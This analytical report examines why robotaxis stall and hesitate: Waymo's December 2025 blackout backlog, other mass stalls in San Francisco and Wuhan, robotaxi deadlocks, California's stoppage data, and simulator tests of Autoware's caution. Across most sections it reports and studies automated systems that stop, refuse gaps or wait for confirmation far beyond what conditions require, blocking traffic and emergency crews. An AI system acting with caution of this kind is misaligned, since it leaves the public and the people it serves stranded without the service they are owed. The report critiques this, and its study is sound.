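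The hotline had already failed during an emergency on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to Waymo without getting an effective response. The blackout was much larger, but Waymo had some warning that its phone line was inadequate for emergencies.

San Francisco acknowledges that it cannot fully separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the power cut. It says a proper assessment would need the duration and location of every stop, which Waymo treats as confidential. A two-minute pause on a quiet street and a half-hour stop outside a fire station each count as one stoppage event. At the hearing on 2 March 2026, the city's supervisors asked how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic, and Waymo's representatives declined to say.

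### Why the cars stopped

Waymo attributes the delays to a precaution it had outgrown. It says it introduced the confirmation requests "out of an abundance of caution" soon after it began operating, and that they worked well in smaller outages. On 20 December, they created a backlog. This explanation fits the other evidence, since most of the crossings went smoothly and nearly all of the long stops ended with the car driving on.

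Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the event was an "operational management failure" because the company could not handle so many cars needing help at once. He said that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and that the company should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began.

Waymo emphasizes the number of questions the cars asked, while Koopman emphasizes the capacity to answer them. The two explanations largely describe the same shortage, since the cars in the queue example stop because they ask too often for the number of people available to answer. But Koopman also holds managers responsible for what they did once the queue had formed. By Waymo's timeline, almost an hour passed between the surge and the suspension, and in the example most of the damage is done within half an hour.

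Suspending service early leaves people without rides when public transport may also be down. Waymo has since become more willing to suspend service anyway. In November 2026, it agreed to pause service in San Francisco before heavy rain and exceptionally high tides, according to *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* (St. Clair, 2026).

Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, offered three further possibilities soon after the event. Smith, a legal scholar who specializes in automated driving, presented them as speculation:

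- The power cut might have disrupted wireless networks, so that the cars could not reach the remote staff.
- The staff might have given advice that the cars rejected as unsafe.
- Waymo might have managed the queue badly, for example by answering requests in an unhelpful order.

A complete loss of communications now looks unlikely, because Waymo reports that its staff were still receiving and answering requests, though slowly. Local gaps in coverage could still have stranded some cars. The role of rejected advice is harder to assess without Waymo's records. It may have contributed to the 4% of stops that ended with a manual retrieval, but it would not explain why the trouble began when requests surged.

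Poor queue management is the most plausible contributing cause of the three. Smith noticed that some of the robotaxis in the videos were blocking others. Suppose one car is stuck in the middle of an intersection and three more are waiting at its edges. If workers answer the three first, those cars still can't move. By the time the way is clear, the scene may have changed enough that they need new answers. In the earlier example, wasting a third of the answers this way would raise the number of standing cars from 429 to 562 and double the wait to 21 minutes.

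SFCTA reports that Waymo has since created a system for triaging problems. This suggests its earlier system was inadequate, though Waymo has not published enough detail to show how much the order in which workers answered requests mattered.

At the hearing, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood questioned Waymo's reliance on workers in the Philippines during a local emergency. Chinmay Jain, the company's director of product management, answered that the workers' location "had no implications" for what happened. He was probably right about the delay, because a worker in Arizona with a hundred requests waiting would take just as long to respond.

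### Whether a pause in traffic is a minimal risk condition

Smith also raised a question of definition with practical consequences. Under SAE J3016, the industry standard for levels of driving automation, a level 4 vehicle that cannot continue should reach a minimal risk condition without human help. At level 3, a person has to be ready to take over when the system prompts them. Robotaxi companies describe their cars as level 4.

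The standard sets no minimum for how safe the stopped position has to be, and Smith had been pressing for one for four years. He argues that a car belongs at level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a genuine minimal risk condition while it waits for help. He thinks level 3 is arguably the better label for a car that stops in a live lane when a human driver would have kept going. By that test, a robotaxi that waits at a dark traffic light until a remote worker answers does not belong at level 4.

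The level 3 label doesn't fit well, because Waymo's remote workers do not take over the driving. Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, calls them drivers "in a very real sense" but agrees that they don't fully operate the car. Smith's more basic point is that if any stop counts as a minimal risk condition, the public can't tell from the term whether the car has left the road clear.

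Setting a minimum would be difficult because some cars have nowhere better to stop. A car with failing brakes, for example, should not cross an intersection to look for a parking space. But most of the cars in the blackout were in working order and crossed the intersection once they had an answer. When Waymo suspended service, it directed its fleet to pull over and park. Many of the stalled cars could therefore probably have reached a safer place to wait.

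### Waymo's fixes and later outages

Waymo reported two technical changes in its January filing. It now gets an automatic alert when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase, so staff can respond sooner. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars the context they lacked in December. Jain told the hearing that in a regional outage, cars at dark lights "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

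Marking the region should help most, because cars would send fewer questions. In the queue example, it would move the fleet from the 20% row of the table to the 5% row or lower. However, a few lights in a blackout area will still be working, and a car that no longer asks has one less protection against mistaking a working light for a dark one. This risk is probably worth taking if the car's cameras rarely miss a lit lamp, but Waymo has not published the error rate needed to check.

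The company also says it has improved its staffing for major incidents, but Sam Cooper, who manages its incident response programme, could not tell the supervisors how many people it had added. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* quotes his admission that "we did not perform well" in answering first responders. It also reports his promise to keep a line of communication open during large events.

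These changes work only if somebody recognizes the outage and marks the right area, and the information reaches the cars. An earthquake could cut power and mobile networks together. Koopman called the blackout "a shot across the bow" for that reason in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. Better handling of dark traffic lights also wouldn't prevent other kinds of mass stall. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026).

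Two weeks later, on the morning of Saturday 18 July, another outage provided a closer test. It cut power to about 121,000 customers in San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Thousands of customers in San Francisco without power, PG&E says* (2026). The report does not mention robotaxis. That is slightly encouraging, since a repeat of December's jams would have been hard to miss, but ABC7 published the report during the outage. The outage may also have been too short to cause similar jams, since power was due back by 12:30 PM and December's trouble began about five hours after the first lights failed.

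The state's quarterly totals cannot show whether the fixes worked. Waymo's California cars stop for remote help so often that another 1,593 stops in one day would have added only about 1% to the total for July to September 2026. A proper test would compare the two outages by the number of requests per dark traffic light and the time cars spent waiting for answers.

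## Other stalls and delays reported from city streets

The blackout is unusually well documented because state regulators questioned Waymo about it and the city kept its own records. For most other stalls, the only evidence is a reporter's notes, a complaint to a city office or a bystander's video. The cause is often a guess, and several of these stalls had nothing to do with caution.

### Phoenix in 2018

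Waymo's early trials around Phoenix produced slow turns and failed merges rather than stalls. Besides the 83-second lane change, The Truth About Cars mentions a video of a van trying and failing to merge onto a freeway. A passenger in the trial said the van was sometimes so cautious that it missed a highway exit. Waymo said it had spent months making the vans more "assertive".

These accounts are fairly good evidence of cars waiting too long for a gap, since reporters, a passenger and Chandler residents all described similar behaviour, but they are eight years old. Each van had a safety driver who could take over, so a hesitation was unlikely to become a long stall. The reporters also saw caution help when a van entering a freeway gave up its merge to avoid an aggressive driver, though the safety driver may have made that choice.

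### San Francisco from 2022 to 2024

Without a safety driver, a car that found no acceptable move could stay where it was until someone came to move it. Fortune's *Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers* describes a Cruise car standing in the middle of an intersection while drivers honked and steered around it. A Waymo car stopped in another intersection just before 9 AM and backed up traffic until staff moved it. Cruise said its cars sometimes "enter a fail state" and pause for extended periods because they err on the side of caution when the safest path is uncertain.

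The city received reports of 92 incidents involving Cruise cars in the second half of 2022. By August 2023, it had almost 600 reports of incidents involving driverless cars, according to *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues, 2023), a presentation by city officials to state regulators. The officials thought this was probably a fraction of the true number. The fire department alone had written about 50 reports of interference that year. Incidents lasted from minutes to hours.

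SFMTA later described the 600 incidents as "various kinds of street interference", and not all of them were stalls. The fire department's reports covered cars that drove into emergency scenes or nearly hit firefighters, as well as cars that stopped in the way. The total also depended on which residents and city workers chose to report what they saw.

The number of reported stalls could rise without the cars getting worse, because they were also driving more. According to the California Public Utilities Commission, driverless passenger mileage in the state grew almost fivefold, from about 138,000 miles in the winter of 2022–23 to 672,000 the following summer.

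The companies had better figures but kept them private. Cruise told federal regulators how often its staff had to retrieve a car, but it blacked out the numbers in the public copy. When state regulators asked San Francisco how many unexpected stops had happened there, the city said it didn't know.

Zhou (2025), in *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness*, recounts that six Waymo cars blocked the on-ramp from Potrero Avenue to Highway 101 on 16 April 2024. Human drivers got out and moved traffic cones so that they could drive past. The first car may have stopped because it could not tell from the cones which way was open, and the other five may have queued behind it. This is a guess, because the story began as a Reddit post and Zhou gives neither a cause nor a duration.

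A line of robotaxis can easily get stuck this way. Sam Gebler, president of the city firefighters' union, told KQED that when the first car can't determine what to do, "the rest turn into paperweights" (*San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle*, 2026). If that happened on the ramp, a problem with one car left six stalled.

### A right turn and a green light

Over several days in early March 2026, residents of Culver City, near Los Angeles, filmed Waymo cars getting stuck while turning right at Washington and Robertson Boulevards. FOX 11's *Rogue Waymo causing traffic jams in Culver City* drew on interviews with residents and a visit to the intersection. Random breakdowns are unlikely to recur at one intersection, so the cause is probably something about the place, such as its pedestrian traffic, its kerb or an error in Waymo's map. Of these, only pedestrian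 traffic would clearly involve caution. Waymo did not reply to the station, so the cause remains unknown.

A more dramatic case has weaker evidence. On 20 May 2026, a woman posted a 91-second TikTok video of herself stuck behind two Waymo cars that did not move at a green light. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* reported a month later that she had waited 50 minutes and sat through ten green lights before calling 911.

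Ten traffic-light cycles in 50 minutes would average five minutes each, which is very long. The numbers make more sense if the ten cycles took 15 or 20 minutes and she spent the rest waiting for help. A short video cannot confirm either number, and she advertises "skits" as well as rants on her channel. Two robotaxis probably did sit through some green lights, but the 50 minutes should not be treated as a reliable measurement.

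### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

The largest mass stall outside San Francisco happened one evening in Wuhan, China, where Baidu runs the Apollo Go robotaxi service. Between 80 and 100 cars stopped on ring roads and other main roads, according to 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese news article published 100 days later. The AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu lists 100 or more. Several drivers could not avoid the stationary cars and rear-ended other vehicles. Police reported no injuries.

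Some passengers spent nearly two hours on an elevated road, unable to get help through the SOS button or the phone in the back seat, until traffic police freed them. The Korean journalist 김 (2026), in *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태*, also reports that emergency calls failed in some of the cars. Other passengers got help sooner. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) quotes a passenger whose car turned a corner and stopped. The screen displayed a message that staff would arrive within about five minutes. After ten minutes, the passenger pressed the SOS button, reached an agent within seconds and got out.

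The Chinese article says the cars stopped where they were as a safety measure after losing contact with Baidu's cloud servers. This is probably right, since the agent also told the passenger that the network had failed. But the police mentioned only a system fault in their preliminary finding, and Baidu had still not published the cause as of early September.

If the cars did lose their connection, they stopped for that reason rather than out of hesitation over traffic. Their designers had presumably decided that a car without a connection should stop at once, even on an elevated road. That choice seems cautious, but it led to rear-end crashes. Waymo's cars are supposed to keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over. A draft Chinese standard completed in June would require robotaxis to handle a lost connection on their own.

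### The Fourth of July fireworks

On 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks show and blocked it for hours. Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote in a letter to the state that the cars had struggled with the growing crowds and traffic even before the fireworks began. By the end of the show, some had stopped in travel lanes and brought traffic to a standstill, trapping Muni shuttle buses.

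Some of the cars then ran out of charge. Drawing on news reports and social media, Trock (2026) wrote in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that people saw cars sit still for as long as 20 minutes and that staff and firefighters needed several hours to clear them. Some had to be towed, according to *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*, an entry in The Machine Record's online registry of AI incidents. Waymo blamed congestion.

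Although a flat battery is a breakdown, hesitation may have helped to cause it. A car leaving a fireworks show has to find gaps between pedestrians, and under the gap acceptance formula, the average wait rises steeply as more people walk past. If the car needs six clear seconds to cross a stream of people who arrive at random, the average wait is 13 seconds at 20 people a minute and more than six and a half minutes at 60. A human driver would creep forward until somebody let the car through. Nobody has published data showing whether Waymo's cars got stuck in this way, and human drivers were stuck in the same traffic.

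A stationary electric car uses little energy. If its computers, sensors and air conditioning draw 4 kilowatts, a 90 kilowatt-hour battery loses less than 5% of its charge per hour. The cars that ran out of charge in the jam had therefore probably entered it with little left. Sending them to charge earlier would have prevented the flat batteries but not the gridlock.

### Why robotaxis block one another

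Robotaxis also get stuck facing each other. In a November 2024 video that Zhou describes, two Waymo cars wait behind an Amazon van on a San Francisco street. A third car, coming the other way, has stopped while apparently trying to pass the van, and a fourth is stuck behind the third car.

Two human drivers who meet in a narrow space usually sort it out in seconds, because one is less patient, waves, or backs up. Two cars with the same software may not differ in these ways. If each car waits whenever the other might move into the space, neither moves. If each is programmed to try again after three seconds, both start together, detect each other moving, and stop. People who step the same way in a corridor have this problem too, but their timing soon begins to differ.

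Traffic law does not always settle who goes first at a four-way stop. When two cars on crossing roads arrive together, the usual US rule gives priority to the one on the right. If four cars arrive together, each has another on its right, so all four would wait indefinitely if they strictly followed the rule.

Random delays would help. Suppose each car waits a random time of up to five seconds before trying again, and needs half a second to notice that the other has started. They will start within half a second of each other, and get stuck again, about 19% of the time. After three attempts, the chance that they are still stuck is below 1%.

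Random delays work only if there is room for one car to go first. In the street with the Amazon van, one car may have had to reverse, which it couldn't do until the car behind it reversed first. The rear car detects only a stationary vehicle ahead, which is normally a reason to wait. A company could coordinate its own cars from a central system, but coordinating cars from different companies is harder.

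In Austin in November 2026, a Waymo car turned right into the wrong lane and stopped nose to nose with a Tesla Cybercab, a robotaxi, while a second Waymo car came up behind the Cybercab. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) is based on a passenger's posts and photographs and gives no duration for the stop.

The Austin stand-off began with a driving error and the best-known one began with a collision, so neither is a clear example of cars getting stuck by each yielding to the other. The best-known one appears in a San Francisco video from December 2025 that drew more than four million views. Waymo confirmed that two of its empty cars had touched at low speed during a multi-point turn on a congested dead-end street. They blocked a third Waymo car until staff drove the first two away. A car should normally stop after even a slight collision.

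Ahmed Banafa, a professor at San José State University, told Zhou that the December incident exposed a weakness in how self-driving cars deal with one another, because they rely on "rigid rules" while people use eye contact and body language. His explanation is plausible, but he was commenting from outside the company. Of the three cases, only the one involving the Amazon van looks like a pure deadlock, and the evidence for it is one short video.

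Robotaxis will meet each other more often as fleets grow. If they make up 1% of the cars on a street, two cars that meet at random will both be robotaxis once in 10,000 encounters. At 10%, it will be once in 100, so ten times as many robotaxis create about a hundred times as many chances for a stand-off. The rate is probably higher near depots and popular pick-up points, where robotaxis gather.

### Which stalls were caution

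Some stops had causes other than excessive caution. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes how a routing error sent a Waymo car onto Highway 101, although the car was not approved for freeways. It stopped in the right-hand lane because there was no shoulder. Four vehicles got around it safely, but after two minutes and 18 seconds, a Honda driver tried to do the same and there was a crash. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* reports that on 18 November 2026, one Waymo car blocked a flooded San Francisco intersection and floodwater apparently disabled another.

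The day before, a Waymo car got stranded on trolley tracks in San Diego. The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks* reports that it reversed through the lowered gate to get clear as a train approached. Breaking the gate was presumably better than staying on the tracks, but why the car stopped there is unknown.

| Likely cause | Cases | Excessive caution? |
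|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a gap | Turns and merges around Phoenix, 2018 | Yes, in many cases |
| Doubt about the scene | Some San Francisco stops, 2022–23; freeway on-ramp, 2024 | Probably |
| Robotaxis facing one another | Amazon van, 2024 | Probably |
| Robotaxis facing one another after a driving error or collision | Dead-end street, 2025; Austin, 2026 | Not at first |
| Lost connection | Wuhan, 2026 | Not hesitation, though stopping in the lane may have been too cautious a design |
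| Heavy traffic and crowds | San Francisco, 4 July 2026 | Possibly |
| Flat battery | Some of the same cars on 4 July | No |
| Routing error | Highway 101 | No |
| Flooding | San Francisco, November 2026 | No |
| Unknown | Culver City, the green light and San Diego, all 2026 | Cannot tell |

The clearest evidence of cars waiting too long for gaps is also the oldest. Waymo may have largely fixed the problem, but the record would look much the same if it hadn't, because the news covers rows of stalled robotaxis and not a single car that wastes a green light. Waymo also had problems besides hesitation in 2026. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the DMV banned its cars from the state's freeways that November as an "imminent hazard".

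### What California collects and publishes

California's stoppage reports should eventually be better evidence than videos. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) requires operators to report when and where each stoppage of two minutes or more happened, whether a passenger was aboard and how it ended. If staff went to the car, the operator must also report when they set out and arrived.

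The biggest omission from the Commission's list of required details is the cause of each stop, even though the Commission wrote that the data would let it monitor causes. An analyst with the full reports could identify every stop that blocked an intersection, but could not tell which stops resulted from hesitation. The list is a minimum, and Commission staff can add to it.

The record also starts too late to cover Cruise. San Francisco wanted operators to report all their earlier driverless stops, but the Commission required data only from January 2025, after Cruise's robotaxi service had ended. For the first three months, operators had to report every stop of two minutes or more, whether or not the car needed help, so those figures are not comparable with later ones.

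Much of what operators file is not public. In August 2026, the CPUC's web page for these filings, *AV Program Quarterly Reporting*, listed 18 reports on Waymo's commercial service, covering March 2022 to June 2026. Waymo had claimed confidentiality for parts of every report, and the page described all the claims as "currently under review". San Francisco had asked the CPUC to decide in advance which details would be public, but the CPUC chose to wait until an operator had made a complete claim covering the new data.

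When Waymo released its total for the blackout in January 2026, it said it still claimed confidentiality for fleet-wide stoppage figures. Some figures have come out since, including the rate of 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles, but that rate does not separate stops by cause. Nobody outside the company can calculate how often its cars block a lane because their software cannot determine what to do.

Complaints are a poor measure of how often the cars stall. Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*, a summary of Waymo's filings for 2025, reports 13 complaints of all kinds per 100,000 trips in the fourth quarter. The stoppage figures for the third quarter of 2026 work out to about 4,000 stops per 100,000 trips. Most of those stops may have been too short to bother anyone. But the complaint rate also fell slightly between the third and fourth quarters of 2025, even though the blackout happened in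 the fourth. Most people held up by a stalled car are not its passengers, and they may not know where to complain.

Delays caused by self-driving cars cannot yet be compared with those caused by human drivers. People also double-park, break down and miss green lights while looking at their phones, but no agency counts how often they hold up a lane for two minutes. Police reports provide a human baseline for crashes, but nothing equivalent exists for delays. California's definition would not provide one, because it would count human drivers' breakdowns but miss nearly all their hesitation, which ends without outside help. A fair comparison would require timing self-driving cars and human drivers at the same intersections.

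## Measured caution and its effects on other drivers

Caution is easier to measure in a simulator than on the street, because a simulator can run the same encounter many times and record every distance. Liu and colleagues at the University of Michigan used a simulator to give a kind of driving exam to Autoware, the open-source software that stopped at a green light in another of their tests.

### A driving exam with five grades

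The exam has 14 tasks, such as turning left across traffic, following another car and reacting to a pedestrian. The researchers created 783 cases with different starting distances and speeds, and ran each one three times. A collision in any run fails the whole task.

For most tasks, the researchers calculated how hard the car would have to brake or accelerate to avoid a crash, and compared this with recordings of human driving. They left out cases that needed only routine braking and cases in which no car could avoid a crash. The exam therefore covers tight encounters and provides little evidence about whether the car would refuse a comfortable ten-second gap, the kind of hesitation that annoys the drivers behind.

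Runs without a collision receive one of five grades: aggressive, assertive, normal, conservative or ultra-conservative. One measure is how long the car waits to enter a shared space after the other road user has left it. Less than 1 second is aggressive, 1.5 to 2 seconds is normal, 2 to 5 is conservative and anything longer is ultra-conservative. The researchers took these thresholds from earlier work on near-misses. They set some others themselves, including most of those for how far the car should stay from the shared space, and call them "engineering calibrations".

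The last column of the table gives the share of runs that received either of the two cautious grades. Where two paths cross, this column covers the car's behaviour before the crossing point.

| Task | Cases | Runs with a collision | Runs graded cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| React to a car cutting in | 36 | 0% | 81% |
| Follow another car | 40 | 0% | 87–100%, depending on the phase |
| React to a car drifting over from the next lane | 36 | 0% | 34% |
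| React to a stopped car partly blocking the lane | 84 | 0% | 67% |
| React to a pedestrian at a crosswalk | 50 | 0% | 38% |
| React to a light turning yellow | 40 | 0% | 0% |
| Turn left across oncoming traffic | 91 | 2.6% | 69% |
| Go straight while another car turns right | 72 | 2.8% | 16% |
| Enter a roundabout | 40 | 6.7% | 78% |
| Turn right | 37 | 32% | 33% |
| Continue around a roundabout as a car enters | 74 | 46% | Less than 1% |
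| Go straight while another car turns left | 99 | 56% | 36% |
| React to an oncoming car in its lane | 51 | 71% | 6% |
| React to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk | 33 | 79% | 0% |

Autoware passed the first six tasks and failed the other eight. The researchers graded the six it passed in 11 phases, and most runs were cautious in six of those phases. When following another car at a steady speed, Autoware stayed a median of 8.5 seconds behind it, while the normal range is 0.9 to 2.2 seconds. When that car stopped, Autoware stopped about 7.5 metres short of it, while 1 to 3 metres is normal.

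It was also slow to move off after a pedestrian had used a crosswalk. In 37 of the 150 runs, it had not entered the crosswalk when the test ended. In 103 of the other 113, it waited at least two seconds after the pedestrian was clear, and in 62 of those it waited at least five.

The exact percentages may be somewhat unreliable, because the summary doesn't always follow the rule that a run's overall grade should match its least cautious measure. In the left-turn task, for example, the detailed results include 18 collision-free runs in which the car entered the shared space less than a second after the other vehicle left. A gap that short counts as aggressive, but the summary shows no aggressive runs at that stage.

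### Why a cautious car still crashed

Before the crossing point, 66% of the left-turn runs were graded ultra-conservative, the most cautious rating. Even so, seven of the 273 runs ended in a collision.

The braking data help explain how both could happen. When another car cut in, Autoware slowed at an average of 1.7 to 2.1 metres per second squared in every run, while the braking it needed to avoid a collision ranged from 0.1 to 4.9. Almost the same response was therefore far too strong in some runs and too weak in others. Autoware still avoided collisions in the cut-in task, but it had seven in the left turn. In those seven, it was already braking when the case began, at an average of 1.9 to 2.7 metres per second squared, but it needed between 2.1 and 9.4.

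Autoware's caution depended on the setting. At a crosswalk, it began braking within 1.5 seconds and never hit a pedestrian. Away from a crosswalk, it braked later or not at all, and hit the pedestrian in 78 of 99 runs. When a stopped car partly blocked the lane, Autoware usually halted 6 to 8 metres away. In a third of the runs it drove past without stopping, once with 24 centimetres of clearance.

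Autoware needed to identify dangerous encounters more accurately. As in the roundabouts, making the car more or less cautious in every encounter would not have solved the problem.

These scores can't substitute for a commercial robotaxi's scores. In a separate simulation of about 3,500 laps through city-style traffic, Autoware crashed about 1,000 times as often per mile as an average human driver. The researchers also tried two of the tasks on a real track with a Tesla running Full Self-Driving. It passed all ten cases, but that is too few to grade its caution.

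A software fault caused one stall during the laps. Another vehicle edged slightly into Autoware's path at a small roundabout, and the car planned a new route around it, hit an error and stayed there. The fault occurred only when the two vehicles were in a particular position. Autoware's developers fixed it after the researchers reported it.

### Commercial robotaxis on real roads

There is less evidence from real streets, but some of it is more favorable to self-driving cars. In January 2023, a research team in a helicopter filmed Waymo's driverless cars around Phoenix. Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, used the video to time cars leaving a queue when the light turned green. A robotaxi behind a human-driven car set off about two seconds after it. In an earlier study of three US intersections, human drivers averaged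 2.3 seconds for the second car in the queue and 1.9 for the sixth.

By this measure, the robotaxis were about as prompt as people. However, there were only seven such cases, and the researchers excluded turning cars and the first car in each queue, so the result does not show how much robotaxis delay other drivers while waiting to turn left.

Most other studies of Waymo's driving use the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a set of recordings that the company published for researchers. It contains 103,354 clips of 20 seconds each, all from before 2021. In 169 comparable cases in the dataset, Waymo's cars always took longer to set off than the robotaxis in Phoenix. The driving software may have improved, but some of the difference probably comes from the data. Waymo smooths the recorded movements, which can blur sudden starts and stops. Human drivers also look slow in the dataset, with an average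 of 2.9 seconds for the second car.

The short clips are a particular problem for studying excessive caution because a 20-second clip cannot show all of a 40-second wait to turn left. *Interaction Dataset of Autonomous Vehicles with Traffic Lights and Signs* (2025) collects the clips in which Waymo's cars meet traffic lights and stop signs, so it is useful for modelling how the cars brake and pull away. But these clips are also too short to show long waits in full.

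The dataset works better for lane changes, which take only a few seconds. Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025) examined 7,636 of them in *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, using features such as the angle and duration of the manoeuvre to sort vehicles into a cooperative group and a more aggressive one. More of Waymo's cars than human-driven ones fell into the cooperative group, both when changing lanes and when another vehicle moved in ahead of them. This fits the cars' cautious reputation, but the researchers present the work as a demonstration of a method and warn against drawing conclusions from such inaccurate data.

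### Cutting in front of a Waymo car

Cautious cars may also change how people drive around them. Alhuraish and colleagues searched the dataset for drivers who cut in front of another vehicle, and found 706 cases ahead of a Waymo car and 3,172 ahead of a human-driven one. The median gap, measured from the back of the car cutting in to the front of the one behind, was 7.58 metres ahead of Waymo's cars and 9.57 metres ahead of human-driven ones.

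The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small compared with the variation among drivers. If one cut-in ahead of a Waymo car and one ahead of a human-driven vehicle were picked at random, the Waymo car's gap would be shorter about 57% of the time. However, 9% of cut-ins ahead of Waymo cars left less than 5 metres, compared with 14% of those ahead of human-driven vehicles.

Drivers who cut in ahead of the Waymo cars were also travelling faster, at a median of 52 km/h compared with 38 km/h in the other group. People normally need more room at higher speeds, so this should have reduced the difference in gaps. When the researchers compared only cases in which the vehicle behind was travelling at 40 to 65 km/h, the median gap was still 7.51 metres for the Waymo cars and 9.25 metres for the other group.

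Vehicles travelling at the same speed can still be in different situations. The human-driven vehicles could be up to 75 metres from the Waymo car, in denser or lighter traffic. Waymo's cars also tend to leave more space ahead of them, which gives other drivers more chances to move in. Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

Two explanations have been proposed for the shorter gaps. Drivers may be taking advantage of a car they expect to give way, or they may see less risk because they trust it to brake smoothly. The recordings cannot show what a driver was thinking, but they date from before 2021, when most drivers had little experience of self-driving cars, so deliberate exploitation is less likely.

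The paper has inconsistencies that make the danger hard to judge. It states that 91% of the time the Waymo car was at least as fast as the one cutting in, but its median speed difference implies that the car cutting in was usually faster, by about 7 km/h. If so, the gap was growing by nearly two metres every second. The paper also gives a median of 12.1 metres for the smallest distance during the manoeuvre, which is impossible if the median gap partway through was 7.58 metres.

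Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that self-driving cars keep at least two metres of extra room when vehicles are alongside. The extra room would give the car more time to respond, but it might also lead more drivers to cut in.

### When everyone knows the car will yield

The worry about exploitation comes from game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. If neither does, they crash. Two people who want the same space at an intersection face a similar choice.

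Like a planner at a left turn, each driver weighs the risk of a crash against the time lost by waiting. Suppose a driver would lose 3 seconds by yielding and would give up a million seconds, or about 12 days, to avoid a crash. Going first is then better only if the chance that the other car does not yield is below three in a million. Nobody can be that sure of a stranger, so most people hold back when the other driver seems determined to go. But if the other car always yields, that chance is zero, and going first is the best choice no matter how bad a crash would be.

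In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, Millard-Ball (2018) applied this reasoning to crosswalks and concluded that pedestrians will be able to "behave with impunity" because self-driving cars avoid risk. According to his university, UC Santa Cruz, he was considering cities where most vehicles drive themselves. Today, a pedestrian who steps out without looking is still more likely to encounter a car driven by a human.

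A car that yields to everyone could also be unable to use its legal right of way. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) gives the example of a cautious car that is already crossing a one-lane bridge when a driver comes the other way and refuses to stop. The cautious car has the right of way but has to back off the bridge to avoid a collision.

### What people do when a car yields

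*Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) analyzes an experiment in which 50 people drove through a virtual intersection with yield signs, each time arriving at about the same moment as an automated car. One version of the car always yielded, another never did, and a third copied how human drivers had behaved in earlier trials.

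| The automated car | Person went first | When the car had the right of way | When the person had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always yielded | 76% | 72% | 81% |
| Behaved like a human driver | 58% | 45% | 69% |
| Never yielded | 5% | 4% | 5% |

The first column also includes trials in which the right of way was unclear.

Having the right of way made people much more likely to go first with the human-like car, but it mattered much less with the car that always yielded. That car often lost its turn, as people went first in nearly three-quarters of the trials in which they should have waited. This doesn't prove they were exploiting it, since drivers ordinarily go when another car slows down to let them.

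People let the always-yielding car go first in about a quarter of trials, so they did not act as if it would always yield. They might start to act that way after meeting the same kind of car every day for a year.

Aggressive drivers may be more likely than others to take advantage of an automated car's caution, but the evidence is weak. In *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic*, an experiment with 36 drivers, those with an aggressive driving style had 2.6 times the odds of making an aggressive choice against an automated car as against a human-driven one. However, the researchers found no significant difference between the two kinds of car across all drivers, and no clear sign that the effect varied with driving style.

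In *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians*, Şahin, Hemesath and Boll (2022) found that 36 participants in a virtual-reality game jaywalked more often in front of automated vehicles. The game rewarded participants for breaking the rules and could not hurt them, so it probably overstates how often they would jaywalk on a real street.

*Ready to bully automated vehicles on public roads?* (2020) surveyed 998 drivers in China and South Korea. Men and younger drivers reported a stronger intention to drive aggressively around automated cars. What drivers say they intend to do may not match what they do in traffic.

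InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It’s Not Just Her* quotes a driver as saying that "even if it's not my right of way, I'll still go first" because she knows the car will stop. Other Austin residents in the article think Waymo's cars have become more aggressive, which would make going first riskier than she assumes.

Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested the game of chicken with a real vehicle by asking 27 people to walk across its path 20 times each. The vehicle chose between full and half speed partly at random, so pedestrians could not be sure it would yield. When the two were on course to meet, the pedestrian went first 57% of the time. The researchers kept moving the vehicle's starting point to make the contest close, so this figure doesn't measure natural behaviour. For safety, the vehicle also moved at only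 0.2 metres per second, and the participants had to take very small steps.

A researcher on board had to make three emergency stops. The pedestrians involved said they had been testing whether the researcher would stop the vehicle, and that they would not have been so aggressive without someone on board to stop it. A guarantee that the vehicle would stop had encouraged them to step in front of it, much as Millard-Ball's model predicts.

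### When a cautious car is hit from behind

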